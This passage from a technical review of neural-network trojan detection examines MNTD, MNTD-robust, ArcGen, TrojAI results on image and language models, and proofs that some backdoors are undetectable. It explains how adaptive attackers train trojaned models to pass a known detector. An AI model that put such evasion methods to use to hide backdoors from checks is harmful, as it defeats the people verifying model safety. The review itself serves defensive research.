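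On CIFAR-10, MNTD scored only 68% to 71% on patches, even with familiar architectures. One of these networks has the same basic layout as the one Xu and colleagues used, where MNTD scored 92%. But Yang and colleagues trained theirs to 86% accuracy, compared with 61% in the original experiment. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that MNTD is sensitive to training, though Yang and colleagues also used fewer shadow models and mixed three architectures.

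Their own detector, ArcGen, generates its trojaned training models as MNTD does but processes their outputs differently. Networks with different architectures give different outputs on the same queries, even when they contain the same trojan. ArcGen therefore passes the outputs through extra layers that turn them into features, and trains those layers with two additional goals:

- A second network tries to identify the architecture from the features, and the layers learn to make this impossible.
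- The defender plants the same trojan in several architectures, and the layers learn to give the resulting networks similar features.

On traffic signs with patches, ArcGen scored 94%, 84% and 62% on the three unseen architectures. Without the two alignment goals, it scored 59%, 51% and 49%, about the same as MNTD, so alignment accounts for most of the gain. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune MNTD well. Still, MNTD's scores dropped sharply from seen to unseen architectures within a single setup, so poor tuning alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

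ArcGen was also compared with MM-BD, a detector that needs no shadow models. MM-BD looks for a class whose score can exceed all the others by an unusually wide margin. On the same traffic-sign attack, MM-BD scored 79% on MobileNetV2 and 74% on ShuffleNetV2, where MNTD scored 57% and 52%. A detector trained on thousands of shadow models can therefore do worse on an unfamiliar architecture than one that uses none. Neither MM-BD nor MNTD did better than guessing on EfficientNetB0.

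Yang and colleagues' results are more encouraging about new triggers. They tested MNTD on traffic-sign networks with triggers that slightly warp the image or reduce its number of colours. The jumbo formula can't represent either kind of trigger, but MNTD still scored at least 98% on architectures from the training set. However, both attacks use special training procedures, while the benign networks were trained normally, so MNTD may have detected the difference in training in addition to the trojans.

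### Larger models and the TrojAI programme

The largest body of evidence on trojan detection comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence community. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results. They concern detectors other than MNTD, but are relevant to the choice between learning from example models and searching for a trigger.

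Reese and colleagues consider trigger reverse-engineering arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. Methods that look for statistical anomalies in the weights were faster but became much less effective on large models. A team from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts, which included two co-authors of ABS, achieved AUCs of 90% to 100% in twelve rounds covering images, text and object detection. But another team's reverse-engineering methods scored only 61% to 71% on image classifiers.

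The success on larger models, despite Neural Cleanse's failures on deep networks, may reflect the years the TrojAI teams had to improve on that early version of the approach. Their methods still share some of its assumptions. Reese and colleagues note that these methods rely on the trigger being small and consistent, can struggle when several triggers lead to the same label, and often need a lot of computation.

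Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, show what can happen when an attack breaks such assumptions. They trained 288 object detectors, sampling the trojans at random much as MNTD does, with triggers that disrupt a whole scene. ODSCAN, a reverse-engineering method whose authors include members of the Purdue team, classified every model as benign. It looks for a local trigger that changes one particular class into another, but these attacks have no such pair of classes. Like Yang and colleagues, this group was proposing a competing backdoor detection method.

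The TrojAI evaluators checked whether detectors had become too specialized by running those from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's second-round detectors did well on that round's models, generalized a little to the third round and did poorly on the fourth. Another team's third-round detectors did well on their own round and poorly on the second and fourth. Since all three rounds involved the same kind of task, even a modest change in the test models could make a good detector perform poorly. The teams had to do substantial new work to move from images to language.

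Two teams reached an AUC of 100% on large language models in a 2024 round, but Reese and colleagues call the security of these models an unsolved problem and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. They point out that the number of possible text inputs is enormous and that a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, with no fixed wording to search for. MNTD's shadow models for text would not represent such triggers, because their trojans respond to one or two inserted words.

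## Attackers who know the detector, and MNTD-robust

An adaptive attacker knows the detector and trains the trojaned model to evade it. The preceding tests included no such attackers. Xu and colleagues found that adaptive attackers defeat plain MNTD almost every time, and designed a second version, MNTD-robust, to resist them.

### Why a fixed detector is weak

Plain MNTD uses the same ten queries and the same meta-classifier for every model it checks. An attacker who has copies of both can score a trojaned model before releasing it. The attacker can also train the model to get a benign score while staying accurate on clean inputs and making the chosen mistake on triggered ones. These goals hardly conflict, because the trojan has to work on inputs that carry the trigger, while the detector uses only the outputs for ten inputs that usually don't. The model can therefore learn to produce outputs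 for those ten that resemble a benign model's.

Xu and colleagues gave the attacker the whole detector, including the queries and the meta-classifier's parameters. They report that the trojaned models could always evade it, with a negligible loss of accuracy on clean inputs and almost no effect on the trigger's success rate. In a conference poster, they put the evasion rate above 99%. Yang and colleagues later found that attackers who knew the detector could reduce MNTD's performance to nearly that of random guessing. *On Model Outsourcing Adaptive Attacks to Deep Learning Backdoor Defenses* (2024) also reports evading MNTD, along with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

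Xu and colleagues point out that the defender could keep the detector's parameters secret. But if the same detector stays in use for years, one leak compromises every later check. MNTD-robust addresses this by making the secret parameters easy to replace.

### How MNTD-robust works

In plain MNTD, training adjusts the meta-classifier and the queries together. MNTD-robust leaves the meta-classifier random and trains only the queries:

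1. Draw every parameter of the meta-classifier at random from a normal distribution.
2. Hold those parameters fixed and tune the queries on the stored shadow models, until the random meta-classifier scores trojaned models higher than benign ones.
3. Send the tuned queries to the target model and run its outputs through the same meta-classifier.
4. Draw new parameters, and tune new queries, for the next detection task or batch of models.

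It may seem odd that a random meta-classifier can detect anything. A small invented example shows how the queries make up for it. Suppose the target model has two classes, A and B, the detector uses one query, and the random draw produces this rule:

score = 2 × P(A) − P(B)

Tuning then looks for an input on which trojaned shadow models give A a higher probability than benign ones do. If the trojaned models give A a probability of 0.7 and the benign ones 0.4, their scores are 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 and 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. Another draw might produce the rule 2 × P(B) − P(A). Tuning would then look for an input on which trojaned models give B the higher probability instead, and would arrive at a different query. A model built to look benign on the first query could still look trojaned on the second.

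The real detector has many more values to adjust. For digits, the defender can tune all 7,840 pixel values in the ten queries.

The defender must keep the random parameters and the queries tuned to them secret, but the attacker may know the rest of the procedure. Xu and colleagues allow the defender to reuse one draw of the parameters for a whole batch of models, provided the attacker doesn't learn it. If the defender has only black-box access and the supplier runs the target model on its own server, the supplier receives the queries during the check, so the defender shouldn't use them again on that supplier's later models.

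Redrawing takes little time because the defender can keep the shadow models, which account for almost all of the 14 hours of preparation. On digits, training the meta-classifier and queries took 125 seconds, about 0.25% of the total. Xu and colleagues don't report how long tuning the queries alone takes, but it should be similar, since the defender still has to run the queries through the shadow models.

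Even so, redrawing for every model would remove MNTD's speed advantage. Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds per model on the same task, so MNTD-robust is faster only if at least three models share a draw. Training time also grows with the networks. Yang and colleagues needed about 31 minutes to train plain MNTD on 1,536 shadow models in three architectures.

### Results on nine tasks

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD-robust on the nine combinations of dataset and trigger from their main comparison. The AUCs, in percent, were:

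| Task | Plain MNTD, no adaptive attack | MNTD-robust, no adaptive attack | MNTD-robust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 99.8 | 99.4 | 88.5 |
| Digits, blend | >99.9 | 99.5 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 92.0 | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 95.5 | 84.4 | 75.6 |
| Speech, patch | 99.9 | 96.6 | 88.9 |
| Speech, blend | 99.8 | 91.9 | 90.5 |
| Electricity, patch | 98.1 | 99.9 | 97.3 |
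| Electricity, blend | >99.9 | >99.9 | 88.8 |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 89.2 | 96.8 | 94.8 |
| Mean | 97.1 | 96.2 | 89.0 |

Without an adaptive attack, the random meta-classifier's AUC is on average only about one point lower than plain MNTD's, but the difference varies by task. The AUC falls by 11 points for blends on CIFAR-10 and by 8 for blends on speech, while it rises by 5 for patches on CIFAR-10 and by almost 8 on film reviews. Xu and colleagues do not explain the gains. One possibility is that plain MNTD, which has more parameters to train, fits peculiarities of the shadow models that the target models don't share.

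The adaptive attack lowers the mean from 96% to 89%. Blends on CIFAR-10 are the weakest task in both conditions, at 84% and 76%.

When an attacker tries to evade MNTD-robust, its AUC falls on all nine tasks, by between 1 and 18 points. Xu and colleagues nevertheless remark that detection sometimes improves under attack, and they conclude that trying to evade one meta-classifier makes a model easier for another to detect. The improvement appears only when MNTD-robust under attack is compared with plain MNTD without an attack, on CIFAR-10 patches and film reviews. MNTD-robust already scored higher than plain MNTD on those two tasks before the attack, so the comparison is no evidence that trying to evade the detector makes detection easier.

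### What the 89% measures

The attacker in this test knows how MNTD-robust works but not which parameters the defender drew. The attacker draws a separate random meta-classifier, tunes queries for it, and builds a trojaned model that passes it. The defender then checks the model with a different draw, so the 89% measures how well detection works when the attacker has prepared against a meta-classifier other than the defender's.

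Some of the evasion carries over from one draw to another. For blending attacks on digit classifiers, the share of pairs in which a benign model looks more suspicious than a trojaned one rises from 0.5% to 18%. Different draws evidently have something in common, perhaps because the defender tunes all of them to separate the same kinds of shadow model. An attacker who prepared for the whole range of possible draws might exploit this better. Xu and colleagues did not test such an attacker, so the 89% may not hold against one. Yang and colleagues attacked plain MNTD but not MNTD-robust.

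In the abstract of the MNTD paper, Xu and colleagues report about 90% AUC against an attacker with "full knowledge of the system". That phrase is too strong, because the defence depends on what the attacker doesn't know. In their poster, they say more modestly that MNTD-robust "achieves some robustness".

The experiment also does not show how much the random meta-classifier contributes. The attacker had plain MNTD's actual parameters but only a stand-in for those of MNTD-robust. In a closer comparison, the attacker would also have only a stand-in for plain MNTD, a second copy trained from a different random start. If models built to evade that copy often failed against the original, keeping the parameters secret would by itself explain much of the improvement.

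Redrawing also makes it harder to choose a threshold for a single model. The five plain meta-classifiers that Qiu and colleagues trained on the digits needed very different thresholds, and random ones probably vary at least as much, so the defender would have to set a new threshold for each draw. The shadow models may be as unreliable for setting it as they were for plain MNTD.

### Theoretical limits on detecting unknown attacks

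MNTD-robust assumes that the defender can keep a secret from the attacker. A separate question is whether any detector can work when the defender knows nothing about the attack. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under a precise definition of the task, no such detector can work for data as varied as images.

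In this setting, an attacker may replace a share of the training samples with samples from another distribution, and someone then trains a network on the resulting data by a standard method. The detector receives the network's parameters and some extra clean samples, and must decide whether the attacker altered the training data. When altered and unaltered data are equally likely, its error rate must be at most α for every pair of clean and attack distributions that differ enough.

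"Enough" means a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap, so a small β means they barely overlap.

If there are infinitely many possible samples, α cannot be lower than 1/2, which is the error rate of a coin toss. If there are |X| possible samples, the number of training samples N must satisfy

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · log(1/2α))

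When |X| is large, the bound grows roughly as the square root of β|X|. A black-and-white digit image has 784 pixels, so |X| is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. For an error rate of 10% and β of 0.001, the detector would need at least 10¹¹⁶ training samples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the bound is 10³⁶⁹⁷. Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection is feasible only for the smallest tables of data.

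The proof works like the birthday problem. Suppose the clean data is spread evenly over a billion possible samples, and the attacker draws from a secret list of one million of them, chosen at random. The two distributions barely overlap, since the list covers only a thousandth of the possibilities. But if the attacker draws 100 samples, the chance that any sample appears twice is about 0.5%. Without a repeat, someone who doesn't know the list cannot tell the 100 samples from clean ones. A detector that must work for every possible list will therefore fail on some of them.

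Several of the theorem's conditions fit MNTD. MNTD's threat model allows the attacker to poison data in any way, and its black-box access gives it less information than the theorem's detector has. No number of clean samples can overcome the bound, because it holds even for a detector that sees the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly.

However, MNTD does not have to treat every attack distribution alike, because the jumbo distribution supplies a family of likely attacks. Pichler and colleagues say that a detector needs assumptions about the attack or the data, and that their theorem is compatible with successful detection in specific scenarios. A detector that knows the exact attack distribution only has to choose between two known possibilities, which can be easy. MNTD falls between that case and knowing nothing about the attack. The theorem implies that MNTD cannot detect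 every conceivable attack, but leaves open whether it generalizes from the jumbo distribution to many others.

The theorem also defines a backdoored model by its training data, whether or not the model misbehaves. In the proof's hardest cases, the altered data almost always look exactly like clean data, so training on them would generally produce the same kind of network. Such a network need not contain a working trojan, and a user would lose little by accepting it. Pichler and colleagues construct a small two-class example in which the altered data change the classifier's decisions and still pass a statistical test. But that attacker knows the test in advance, so the example shows that a fixed detector can be evaded, not that working trojans are undetectable in general.

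*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) applies a definition from cryptography to trojans that the attacker can use. A backdoor is undetectable if nobody can distinguish the networks it produces from those produced by a given ordinary training method. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) separates two versions of this standard. The white-box version requires that no efficient test can tell the networks apart, even with their full architecture and weights. The black-box version requires this only of tests that send inputs and read outputs, as MNTD does.

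The definition covers tests that make random choices, so it also applies to MNTD-robust. Against a trojan that met the black-box standard, both versions of MNTD would do no better than guessing, and a new random draw would not help. The trojans in Xu and colleagues' experiments fall well short of that standard, because MNTD can tell most of them from benign models.
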